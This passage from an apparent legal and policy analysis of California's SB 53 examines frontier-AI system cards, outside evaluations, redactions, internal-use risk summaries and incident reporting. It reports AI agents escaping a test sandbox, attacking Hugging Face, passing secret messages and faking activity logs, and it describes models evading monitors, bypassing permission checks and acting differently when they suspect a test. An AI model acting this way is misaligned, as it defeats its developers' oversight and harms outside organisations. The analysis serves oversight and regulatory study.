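The CB-2 conclusion is harder to assess because no score determines it. Anthropic relied heavily on weaknesses that testers noticed. The model rarely had new ideas, made scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, and gave figures for yields and doses that turned out to be guesses.

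The planning exercise suggests the opposite. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and Anthropic and its partner in the exercise, the Frontier Design Group, agreed that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. But Anthropic does not describe the specialists as world-leading, so the exercise could not show whether the model can replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic acknowledges some uncertainty and kept the extra biological safeguards it had used for the previous model.

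MCNAIR reviewed this part of the card and urged Anthropic to expand its trials with people and to work with third parties on new tests and independent risk assessments. As far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic had not introduced a new automated CB-2 test since May 2026.

The November card for Mythos 5.2 also leaves the threshold vague. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes its account of a similar exercise. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5, but no team scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model is below CB-2, but wants to know what higher number would have put it over that threshold.

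#### Cyberattacks

Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as its strongest models so far at cyber tasks. Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5, another recent model, on almost all the tests in the card, including ExploitGym and a test based on the Firefox 147 web browser.

The executive summary gives an overall level of risk for misalignment but not for cyber. For cyber, it describes safeguards instead, and says Anthropic had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, a way of tricking Fable 5.1 into ignoring its safeguards. Anthropic chose to let the filters block some harmless requests as a safety margin, but it allows every user to search source code for vulnerabilities.

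These findings only partly address the Act's definition, which covers cyberattacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. A model that excels at finding flaws for a human expert may still be unable to run a billion-dollar attack alone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, comes closer to a conclusion about danger, reporting that Anthropic saw no sign that the model could develop novel offensive capabilities.

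#### Loss of control

For loss of control, the card updates Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). The report uses eight claims to argue about the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

Mythos 5.1 makes that claim somewhat harder to defend. Anthropic found that the model was among the best it had tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection and at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. Anthropic calls this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. It had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" in August, after incidents during cybersecurity tests, and it left the estimate at "low".

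Anthropic also monitored internal use of the model and found it getting around safety filters or broken permission checks and, very occasionally, launching helper agents with the checks switched off. Such cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored responses, which could still mean almost 1,000 cases in ten million. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task in each kind of case, and it found no long-term strategic deception. These findings are reassuring, but less so given that the model may be good at evading monitors.

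### What a reader cannot check

A reader cannot rerun most of these tests, because the public does not have the versions of the model that Anthropic used. Refusals would have lowered the scores on some biological tests, so Anthropic ran them on an earlier "helpful-only" version without the usual safety training. It considers that version representative of the released model. But Anthropic writes in its summary of the findings that it ran all the evaluations on the final version, which is hard to reconcile with the more detailed account a few pages later.

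It is also unclear how much the model's behaviour in tests reveals about its behaviour elsewhere. The forum user cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examined the card for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated behaviour audit, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, signals inside the model suggested that it treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice. But cheema found little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. If the model behaved better when it suspected a test, the audit would make it look safer than it is.

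A card can also describe a safeguard accurately without showing that the developer has switched it on everywhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap, from May 2025 to April 2026, in the use of filters meant to stop help with biological weapons. Outsiders learned of the gap only when Anthropic disclosed it in the August *Risk Report*.

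### Describing the role of outside evaluators

The Act requires a large developer to disclose only the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that used none can comply by saying so, and one that used some does not have to disclose how much access they had, how long they worked, who paid them or who controlled what they published.

The Act does not explicitly require the evaluators' findings either. A lawyer could argue that an outside test carried out under the developer's framework is itself an assessment, so the developer must summarise its results. This argument is stronger for a test that the framework requires than for one that an outsider ran independently.

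Anthropic writes in the card for Mythos 5.1 that it ran most evaluations in-house, but that it also engages outside evaluators under its compliance framework and considers their results in launch decisions. OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise less in their frameworks, so either could publish a report that lists no outside tests without obviously departing from its framework.

The word "involved" can also cover very different contributions, such as writing a test, running it or judging the result. SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science, for example, helped develop the long virology tasks in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Even a list of names can be incomplete on release day. Anthropic published the card on 9 June and two days later added a credit for another organisation's contribution to the Virology Capabilities Test.

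#### A full account and a thin one

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of advanced AI agents, tested several of Anthropic's models in 2026. Some of its accounts of these tests are much more detailed than others.

For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic staff member. It could also run its own tests for 10 business days and see the model's reasoning. METR disclosed that the work was unpaid, and that Anthropic could review and edit its summary before METR approved the final text. A reader can tell from these details roughly how much METR knew and how independent it was.

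The June account of Mythos 5 is much less detailed. METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks and a more open-ended research task, and received a little additional information from Anthropic. The tasks were too easy to establish the limit of the model's abilities. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but wanted more time, tests and information to be confident. The account does not state how long METR had access, whether anyone paid METR or whether Anthropic could edit the text.

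Both cases count as third-party involvement under the Act. A developer could describe either one as "METR tested the model before release", and the reader could not tell which kind of test METR ran.

#### What the evaluators published

A developer's short summary can make outside testing sound more conclusive than it was. In the executive summary for Opus 5.5, Anthropic writes that external testing "produced findings consistent with" its own determination about automated AI research. But METR (2026) warned that its work on that model was not meant to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. The two statements are compatible, and METR's warning appears in the same card, but a reader who stopped at the executive summary could mistake METR's limited test for an outside check on the threshold.

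METR was less reassuring after it saw a private version of Anthropic's August report and extensive other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had concluded in the September card that Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold because AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's research.

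Mowshowitz reports that METR later put the acceleration at about 1.9 times, and possibly as high as 3. He also objects to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either. METR's contribution to the Mythos 5.2 card does not help resolve this. METR (2026) wrote it from observations made on 23 September, before completing the high-access study, and refers readers to that study for its broader view. The card's outside assessment was therefore already out of date when the card was published.

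Anthropic's control over METR's publications has varied too. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR has also openly criticised the company, finding that its February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions (METR, 2026).

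### Redactions

A developer may remove information from a transparency report or a framework only when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the full text for five years.

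Suppose a developer removes two paragraphs on how its model evaded a DNA supplier's safety checks. A note reading "some text removed" would not describe the character or justification of the redaction. A better note would read, "We removed two paragraphs on methods of evading DNA screening, because they could help someone make a pathogen." Readers can then see what kind of evidence is missing and why, without learning the methods.

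The best-documented redactions are in the risk reports that Anthropic publishes under its voluntary policy. The Act's redaction rules may not cover these reports, because the rules apply only to documents that a developer publishes to comply with the section on frameworks and transparency reports. The reports still show how a developer can justify a redaction.

In a 2025 pilot report, written before the Act took effect, Anthropic gave two reasons for removing text: publishing it would directly increase the risk of misuse, or it was commercially sensitive "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". The misuse reason would fit the Act's public safety ground. Commercial sensitivity is broader than trade secrecy, since a company might want to hide an awkward fact that is not a trade secret. But Anthropic also weighed commercial sensitivity against the public benefit of disclosure,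 which the Act does not require developers to do for trade secrets.

Anthropic also showed the missing text to METR and asked whether the redactions were appropriate, which the Act does not require. It shared redacted text again in 2026, when METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and received five passages missing from the public version. However, in the contents list of the February 2026 risk report, Anthropic labels one item only "Appendix redacted", which on its own would not meet the Act's standard.

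The most extensive redactions were to METR's own report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Under the terms of METR's access, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that they depended on redacted evidence, and include a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where evidence is missing, but have to trust METR about much of what that evidence shows.

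A developer can often avoid the redaction rules by leaving information out, because the Act asks for summaries, which never include everything. The developer must explain why it redacted a passage, but it doesn't have to explain why it left one out unless the omission makes the summary inadequate or misleading. METR noted something similar in its review of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions, but the report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and survey data that the public could not see. METR did not review whether omitting this material was appropriate.

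The Act also gives no one a routine right to inspect the unredacted text. The Attorney General could seek it in an investigation or a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to suspect that a redaction was improper. The only public clue may be the developer's own description of the redaction.

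## Summarising internal-use risks for the Office of Emergency Services

A developer must publish a transparency report only when it gives outsiders access to a model, and by then its own staff may have used the model for months. Section 22757.12(d) separately requires large frontier developers to regularly send Cal OES a non-public summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

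### Why a model can be dangerous before its release

Developers use their strongest models to build the next ones. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) gives several examples. Anthropic's staff widely used Mythos Preview in the later stages of its development, and Anthropic estimated that it made them four times as productive on average. OpenAI's researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of new versions of Codex. METR later estimated that Anthropic's research as a whole sped up about 1.9 times, less than the gain in staff productivity.

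This kind of work gives a model access that a customer's copy never has, such as access to other models' weights and training code. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised model could manipulate safety research, hide exploitable flaws in software or poison its successor's training data. An employee could also misuse a powerful model that nobody outside the company knows about.

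In-house versions sometimes have fewer safeguards too, such as the "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1 that Anthropic used for some of its biological tests.

Models have already caused trouble from inside developers' test environments. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reports several incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of such environments, reached the open internet and attacked other companies. (One target, in July, was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.)

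### What a developer must send

The Act does not define "internal use". The term's natural meaning includes testing a model as well as working with it, and the 2026 incidents are a good reason to read it that way. It also includes in-house use of a model already available to the public.

Charnock and colleagues define internal use more narrowly than the Act does, concentrating on models that perform "privileged tasks" inside a laboratory, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure. Under the Act, if an employee used an in-house chatbot to plan a biological attack, the risk would count as coming from internal use even if the chatbot had no privileged tasks.

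The words "any assessment" are also broad. A transparency report has to summarise only the assessments a developer made under its framework, but the statute's text in AGORA contains no such limit for assessments of internal use. If a security team writes a memo on whether an agent could copy its own weights to an outside server and then cause a catastrophe, the developer should summarise it for Cal OES, even if the framework never called for the memo.

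The Act does not specify what an internal-use summary must contain, although it lists four things that an incident report must include, among them the date and a short description. A developer might comply with one sentence saying that it had assessed the risk and found it low. The sentence would still have to be honest, because the ban on materially false or misleading statements also applies to what developers tell the state.

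#### The schedule

By default, a developer submits a summary every three months. It can choose "another reasonable schedule" by notifying Cal OES in writing. The Act does not require the agency's approval or explain what is reasonable.

Even under the default three-month schedule, Cal OES can learn about the risks of a model's internal use only after the model is public. This would happen if a developer started using a model in-house on 10 January, assessed it that month, released it on 20 March and sent its summary on 31 March.

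A yearly schedule would be hard to defend. Anthropic released three versions of Mythos between June and November 2026, so a yearly summary could cover two models that newer versions had already replaced.

### A developer with no assessment to summarise

Read literally, section 22757.12(d) requires a developer to summarise its assessments but not to conduct any. A developer that conducted none in a given quarter would have nothing to send, and the Act does not require it to tell Cal OES so. If no summary arrived, the agency could not tell whether the developer had conducted no assessment or had missed its deadline.

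The frontier AI framework fills part of this gap because it must describe how the developer assesses risk from internal use, and the developer must follow the framework.

How much this helps depends on the wording of each company's framework. Suppose one company promises to assess every model before more than 100 employees use it, while another promises to assess internal use "where appropriate". Both then give a new model to 1,000 employees without assessing it. The first company has broken its framework and the second may not have, but neither has an assessment to summarise for Cal OES.

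A lawyer could argue that the second company's framework is itself inadequate, because a company can't describe how it approaches "assessing" a risk that it never assesses. That seems right for a company that makes no assessments. The argument is less useful against one that makes very few, because the Act sets no minimum number.

The limits in how OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks cover internal use therefore carry over to the summaries. If either company assesses more than its framework promises, it must summarise the extra assessments too. A cautious legal department might discourage extra assessments for this reason, since each one creates another document for the state.

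### Cal OES as the recipient

Cal OES mostly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes. According to the Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), it coordinates aid between regions, obtains federal disaster money, distributes grants and is replacing the state's 9-1-1 system. The governor proposed giving it 1,914 positions and $3 billion for 2026–27, with most of the money going to grants and disaster funding.

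The agency also oversees the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which hosts the page for the Act's reporting portal. On that page, Cal OES quotes in full the duty to send summaries but gives no guidance on what they should contain.

#### Confidentiality

Cal OES must take "all necessary precautions" to restrict reports on internal use to personnel with a specific need to know. The Act also exempts the summaries from the California Public Records Act, which lets anyone request a state agency's documents.

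There are good reasons for some secrecy. A summary might explain how an agent got past a monitor, which could help an attacker or another model do the same. Charnock and colleagues also cite METR's concern that companies may look less closely at their own practices if they have to publish whatever they find. But secrecy leaves Cal OES as the only official reader, so the value of the summaries depends heavily on what its staff can understand and do.

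The public records exemption may not cover all correspondence about the summaries. It applies to "a report of assessments", and a developer's letter saying it will send summaries every six months is arguably not one. A journalist could request the letter, though Cal OES might refuse on another ground.

#### Staff and expertise

The governor's budget proposed two positions and $618,000 a year for Cal OES to carry out SB 53, and eight positions for the Attorney General's department. The agenda describes the Cal OES money as paying for the two reporting mechanisms and does not mention analysing what developers send. Late amendments had kept the cost out of the bill's fiscal analysis, so the state had not planned for it when the bill passed. In March, the subcommittee's staff recommended leaving the decisions on these proposals open.

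If the five developers that appear to be covered all report every three months, Cal OES will receive about 20 summaries a year. Two people could probably keep up with reading them. Judging them is much harder, because someone has to recognise when a developer's evidence does not support its conclusion, and that takes experience with AI agents, biological weapons and computer security.

Cal OES has some relevant experience. Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, has since joined the agency from the University of Oxford, according to Singer, Bateman and colleagues. *Government Code section 11549.65*, as reproduced by Public.Law, already requires analysis of threats from generative AI to critical infrastructure, including those that could cause mass casualties. In August, the Governor of California (2026) announced a state initiative to strengthen cyber defences with AI. This experience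 is useful for understanding attacks on a power grid, but less so for judging whether a company would notice its own model sabotaging an experiment.

### What happens to a summary after it arrives

The Act tells Cal OES to do more with incident reports than with internal-use summaries:

| | Incident reports from developers | Internal-use summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Must Cal OES review them? | Yes | Not stated |
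| May Cal OES forward them to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies? | Yes | Not stated |
| Do they feed into the agency's yearly report? | Yes, in anonymised and aggregated form | Not stated |
| Are they exempt from public records requests? | Yes | Yes |

Cal OES can read the summaries, but the Act does not require it to. The Legislature presumably expected someone to read them, since it demanded them, but an agency with two people for the whole Act might reasonably start with the work that the Act requires.

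Forwarding is more doubtful, because when a law permits something for listed documents, courts often infer that it does not permit it for other documents. The need-to-know rule also favours secrecy. But the rule refers to "personnel" without limiting the word to the agency's own staff, so a lawyer could argue that Cal OES may show a summary to someone outside the agency, such as a biologist at the state's health department.

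Suppose a developer's summary describes an in-house agent that found a way to switch off a type of monitor that several developers use. If this was a critical safety incident, the developer must report it separately, and Cal OES may forward that report to the federal government. If nobody was hurt and the event did not demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, it probably was not one. Cal OES would then know about a weakness at several developers but have no clear authority to warn the federal government.

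The Act also gives Cal OES no express power to demand the full assessment behind a summary, question the developer's staff or test the model. In September, Governor Newsom asked officials to study independent verification of the "risk assessments that frontier AI companies are required to file", which seem to include those behind the summaries (State of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026).

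The Governor of California announced the resulting recommendations on 18 November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They go further, calling for independent testing throughout training and development and for transparency into automated AI research. Cal OES was among the bodies consulted, but the recommendations are not law.

### What a good summary would contain

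Charnock and colleagues wrote their paper partly because neither the Act nor the EU's code of practice specifies what developers should disclose about internal use. They compiled a list of questions from earlier research and what companies already publish. The table shows some of these questions, with the drawbacks the researchers discuss.

| Category | Questions for the developer | Main drawback of disclosure |
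|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do in-house models differ from public ones? What share of the company's in-house computing do they use? | Competitors could learn about research strategy and speed up their own work |
| Usage | What tasks do the models do? Do they run for minutes or days without a person steering them? How much of their work on training systems do experts review? | It could expose proprietary methods or attract criticism |
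| Safety mitigations | What safeguards are in place? Has anyone tried to get a model past them? | Attackers or misaligned models could exploit the details |
| Governance | Who has access? Which uses are banned? What happens after worrying behaviour? | It could embarrass the company, or give rivals with similar weaknesses an excuse |

The researchers propose to address most of the drawbacks by publishing a general account and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators. A confidential summary to Cal OES is a good way to share those details.

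One recommendation is that a company that won't answer every question should start with four topics: the behaviours it monitors and how it plans to respond, the capability gap between its in-house and public models, its safeguards, and the share of changes to its training systems that a human expert reviews. These are sensible priorities, but they mostly describe how a company uses its models. The Act calls for a summary of an assessment of catastrophic risk, so a good summary also has to connect those facts to a conclusion about the risk.

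Here is how a fictional developer might write a vague summary and a useful one:

| Matter | Vague version | Useful version |
|---|---|---|
| Models | "Our frontier models" | One unreleased model, which 900 employees have used since 12 April and which is much better at hacking than the public model |
| Use | "Research and engineering" | Agents write training code for up to eight hours without supervision; experts review 6,000 of their 10,000 changes |
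| Monitoring | "Robust monitoring" | In a test, the monitor caught 150 of 200 planted violations; in real use, it caught six attempts to get around access controls |
| Conclusion | "The risk is low" | The risk that an agent steals the weights and attacks critical infrastructure is low, mainly because the agents cannot reach the servers that store the weights |
| Next steps | "We will continue to improve" | Experts will review every change to the training code from 1 August |

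The useful version lets Cal OES estimate how many violations the monitor missed. The monitor caught 75% of the planted violations, so if it is equally good at catching real ones, the six it caught imply about eight in total, two of which it missed. It could easily have missed more, because the violations staff plant may be easier to spot than those of a model trying to hide. Cal OES could also see that nobody reviewed 4,000 changes to the training code, and that the conclusion about stolen weights does not address the risk of sabotage.

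#### When to report

Charnock and colleagues recommend a new report every 90 days or after any significant change in how a developer uses its in-house models, whichever comes first. They also discuss other researchers' proposal to let a report's length depend on how much has changed. If little changed during a quarter, a developer could mostly reaffirm its earlier argument that the models were safe, but it would need to write a full report after a large jump in capability.

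This is better than the Act's default, because a model can become much more dangerous mid-quarter. It still relies on the developer to notice the change and admit it is significant. The researchers acknowledge that frequent changes could also encourage rushed reports.

#### Whether anyone can check it

Charnock and colleagues accept that a developer could understate the risks if no outsider can examine its models. But they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, since regulators can use written reports against them if a claim turns out to be false. This argument is stronger for a public framework than for a confidential summary, because employees, journalists and rivals can't check a summary they have never seen against what they know.

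One suggestion that would help is for developers to publish their summaries of internal-use risks with the sensitive parts removed. This would take little extra work because they already have to write the summaries, and the Act does not prohibit publishing them.

### What developers have published

Developers have voluntarily disclosed a fair amount about internal use in 2026, though not in a common format. Charnock and colleagues describe OpenAI's account of how it monitors its in-house coding agents for signs of misalignment and which teams respond to problems. OpenAI has also published its policy on how employees can raise concerns.

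Anthropic disclosed test results for its Mythos model, including a large improvement in cyber capabilities, before releasing it. It also tested Mythos Preview for misalignment for 24 hours before making it widely available to staff. Readers can evaluate a step this specific. A day is long enough to catch obvious misbehaviour, but probably too short to catch problems that emerge only over weeks of real work.

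Some of the best evidence about internal-use risks has come from outsiders. David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its in-house agents and found several new vulnerabilities. His findings usefully complement the monitoring results in Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1, because those results can't include violations the monitor missed.

METR has also published the first assessment of internal-use risk across several companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily took part and gave METR access to their most capable in-house models, which is more than Cal OES can demand under the Act. Charnock and colleagues do not list xAI among the participants.

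## Reporting critical safety incidents

If something goes wrong with a model, its developer may have to file an incident report within days under section 22757.13, in addition to any summary of the risks of internal use. This duty applies to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, unless the developer chooses to follow federal incident rules that Cal OES has accepted as a substitute. It covers only "critical safety incidents", which may not include a July 2026 cyberattack by hundreds of AI agents.

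### The four kinds of incident

In the statute's text, reproduced by AGORA, any of these is a critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

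Stolen weights and loss of control therefore count as critical safety incidents only if somebody gets hurt. The injury does not have to be serious, so a broken arm is enough. If a criminal gang copied the weights of the world's most capable model but had not yet injured anyone with it, the developer would not have to tell the state.

The category of harm from a catastrophic risk is harder to interpret. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, take it to require harm on the full scale of a catastrophe. Suppose a terrorist follows a model's expert advice and releases a pathogen that kills 20 people but could have killed thousands. On this reading, the developer would not have to report the incident. The harm is too small, and no other category applies because nobody stole the weights, the model stayed under control and it deceived no one. The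 category could also be read to cover this case, on the grounds that the risk of a catastrophe materialised even though fewer people died than might have. That would be a more sensible rule, but it requires a loose reading of the statute's words.

Deception is the only kind of incident that a developer must report before anyone has suffered harm.

The Act also added a slightly different definition of "critical safety incident" to the Labor Code's whistleblower protections. In section 1107, as reproduced by FindLaw, theft of weights counts if it results in "damage to, or loss of, property", even if nobody is hurt. The section also covers all foundation models, not just those above the compute threshold. So a theft that cost a company $10 million could be a critical safety incident under the Labor Code but not one the company had to report. The practical effect is small, because the Labor Code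 uses the term only to identify which employees are protected. The broader definition makes someone whose job is to prevent such thefts more likely to qualify.

### Deadlines

A developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it, and may amend the report if it learns more.

The start of the 15 days can be hard to determine. Suppose engineers notice gaps in a model's activity log on 1 March and conclude on 20 March that the model falsified the log to hide from a monitor. The report is due on 4 April if the 15 days run from that conclusion, but on 16 March, before anyone knew there was an incident to report, if they run from when the engineers noticed the gaps. The Act's wording, "discovering the critical safety incident", favours the later date, but that reading gives a developer more time if it investigates slowly.

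If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Read literally, this rule has a gap, because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. If thieves copied a model's weights and threatened to use them in an attack the next day, the theft would not yet have injured anyone, so the 24-hour rule would not apply, though a responsible company would call the police anyway.

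### What a report contains and who reads it

The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. A fictional developer could cover all of this in three sentences:

"On 3 March, a model we were testing in our offices falsified its activity log to avoid our monitoring. We consider this a critical safety incident because the model could have used the same method to hide a large cyberattack. The incident involved internal use."

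Cal OES would not learn from this how the developer caught the model, how long that took, what instructions the model had, or whether anything similar had happened before. Arnold and Llerena list these among the details that determine how worrying an incident is, and they want the state to have the power to investigate. The second sentence might also deter companies from reporting doubtful cases, since a company would have to put in writing that its model had demonstrated an increased risk of catastrophe.

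Members of the public can use the same confidential portal as developers, so the victim of an attack could report it even if the developer did not. Cal OES must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. The Act also encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the compute threshold.

Cal OES or the Attorney General may forward an incident report to other parts of government, but must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. Neither has to forward a report, even one that describes a weakness other developers share.

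The public will have to rely on the yearly report. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's online list of agency reports, gives the first due date as 1 January 2027 and has a column for a link. The anonymised, aggregated report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. It might give the number of incidents of each kind and how many involved internal use. If there are only one or two incidents, even these counts could identify the company, so the first edition may be very short.

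### The attack on Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, and the test environment was supposed to have no internet access. AI agents running on these models escaped the test environment and attacked the hosting platform Hugging Face, apparently to steal the test answers.

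The California Attorney General sued OpenAI in November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the attack lasted roughly two and a half days. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, METR found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack.

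The known damage was modest. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents accessed five customer datasets but, according to Hugging Face, affected no other customer-facing models or datasets.

Hugging Face detected the attack, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI disclosed five days later that its models were responsible. The Attorney General's complaint states that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Mission Local reports, however, that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, and that Reuters has linked the company's agents to the hijacking of a German website that month.

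Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their models had also gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI's agents also attacked databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government health databases. In another case, agents allegedly gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

According to the complaint, OpenAI has acknowledged to the Attorney General's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, at most a third of the total. These counts do not measure how serious the other incidents were. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all of them.

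### Whether OpenAI had to report the attack

Three of the four kinds of incident are fairly easy to rule out for the attack on Hugging Face:

- There is no public evidence that anyone stole or altered a frontier model's weights, or that the attack injured anyone.
- The attack came nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. In every other respect it closely resembled a catastrophe as the Act defines one, since the agents carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control.
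- OpenAI did lose control of its models, but nobody was hurt.

That leaves deception, where every part of the definition is open to argument.

#### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that the agents might have deceived OpenAI by trying to pass its test with stolen answers. A more innocent explanation, they wrote, was that the agents may simply have used every available means to solve the task. Public accounts at the time did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

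METR's findings, published in late August with the research group Redwood Research, make the innocent explanation much less convincing. The secret messages might have been just coordination, but a faked activity log misleads anyone who relies on it, most obviously the developer. OpenAI could still respond that the agents didn't intend to deceive. That response is weakened by the Act's wording, which refers to deceptive "techniques" rather than intentions. However, the techniques must also have served to subvert the company's controls or monitoring, so faking a log to get past a monitor would qualify, but faking one to get a better test score might not.

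#### Does the exception for evaluations apply?

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concludes that the Act "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. It argues that OpenAI had asked its models to hack, with their safeguards off, and that hacking involves getting around defences.

Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, which fits the text better. The Act excludes only deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, OpenAI had not planned for an attack on a real company, let alone for agents that would deceive their own developer.

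An earlier Anthropic test is a harder case. KQED reports that a researcher challenged an early version of the Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message back. The model did so, then also found a way to reach the wider internet. The exception would clearly cover any deception the model used in the breakout, because the researcher had asked it to break out. Whether the exception would also cover deception in the steps nobody requested depends on how broadly one describes "this behavior".

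#### Did the attack demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk?

Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest part to satisfy. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities makes a catastrophe slightly more likely, and an attack that cost little and injured nobody is far less severe than one that kills 50 people.

An incident can reveal a large risk without doing much damage. Hundreds of agents coordinated a real attack for days, and their developer apparently did not notice until the victim told it. OpenAI itself called this an "unprecedented cyber incident" in a statement quoted by Common Dreams. If the same agents had attacked a hospital network or a power grid, the harm could have been far greater.

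Whether an incident demonstrates an increase in risk depends on the starting point, which the Act does not specify. One sensible choice is the developer's own estimate before the incident. Anthropic, for example, raised its estimate in August after incidents involving its models. If a developer raises its estimate because of an incident, it can hardly claim that the incident demonstrated no increase, but it could still argue that the increase was not material or that its model deceived nobody.

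On the evidence available by September, OpenAI probably met the first two parts of the definition, and there was a reasonable case for the third. If the attack was reportable and OpenAI discovered that on 21 July, its report was due by 5 August. The deadline would have been later if OpenAI learned about the faked logs only after 21 July.

### What the companies and the state have said

There is no public sign that OpenAI or Anthropic reported any of these events to Cal OES, but this is only weak evidence that they did not, because the reports are confidential. KQED notes that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but it is unclear from this whether Cal OES was one of them. Anthropic does not appear to have said publicly whether the Act required it to report its own incidents.

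The state's position is clearer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Cal OES were all on the agenda for a joint California State Assembly hearing on 10 August, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, testified that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. An agency spokesperson later told the site that the Act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

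Snow's conclusion was defensible at the time, but METR and Redwood had not yet published their findings on the faked logs when he testified. The spokesperson's statement does not address those findings either. Every reporting law excludes some incidents, so the statement does not establish whether this incident was excluded.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the Act. Senator Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered the Act strong. He later told Mission Local that his earlier bill, the vetoed SB 1047, would have covered the attack.

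### Proposals to widen the definition

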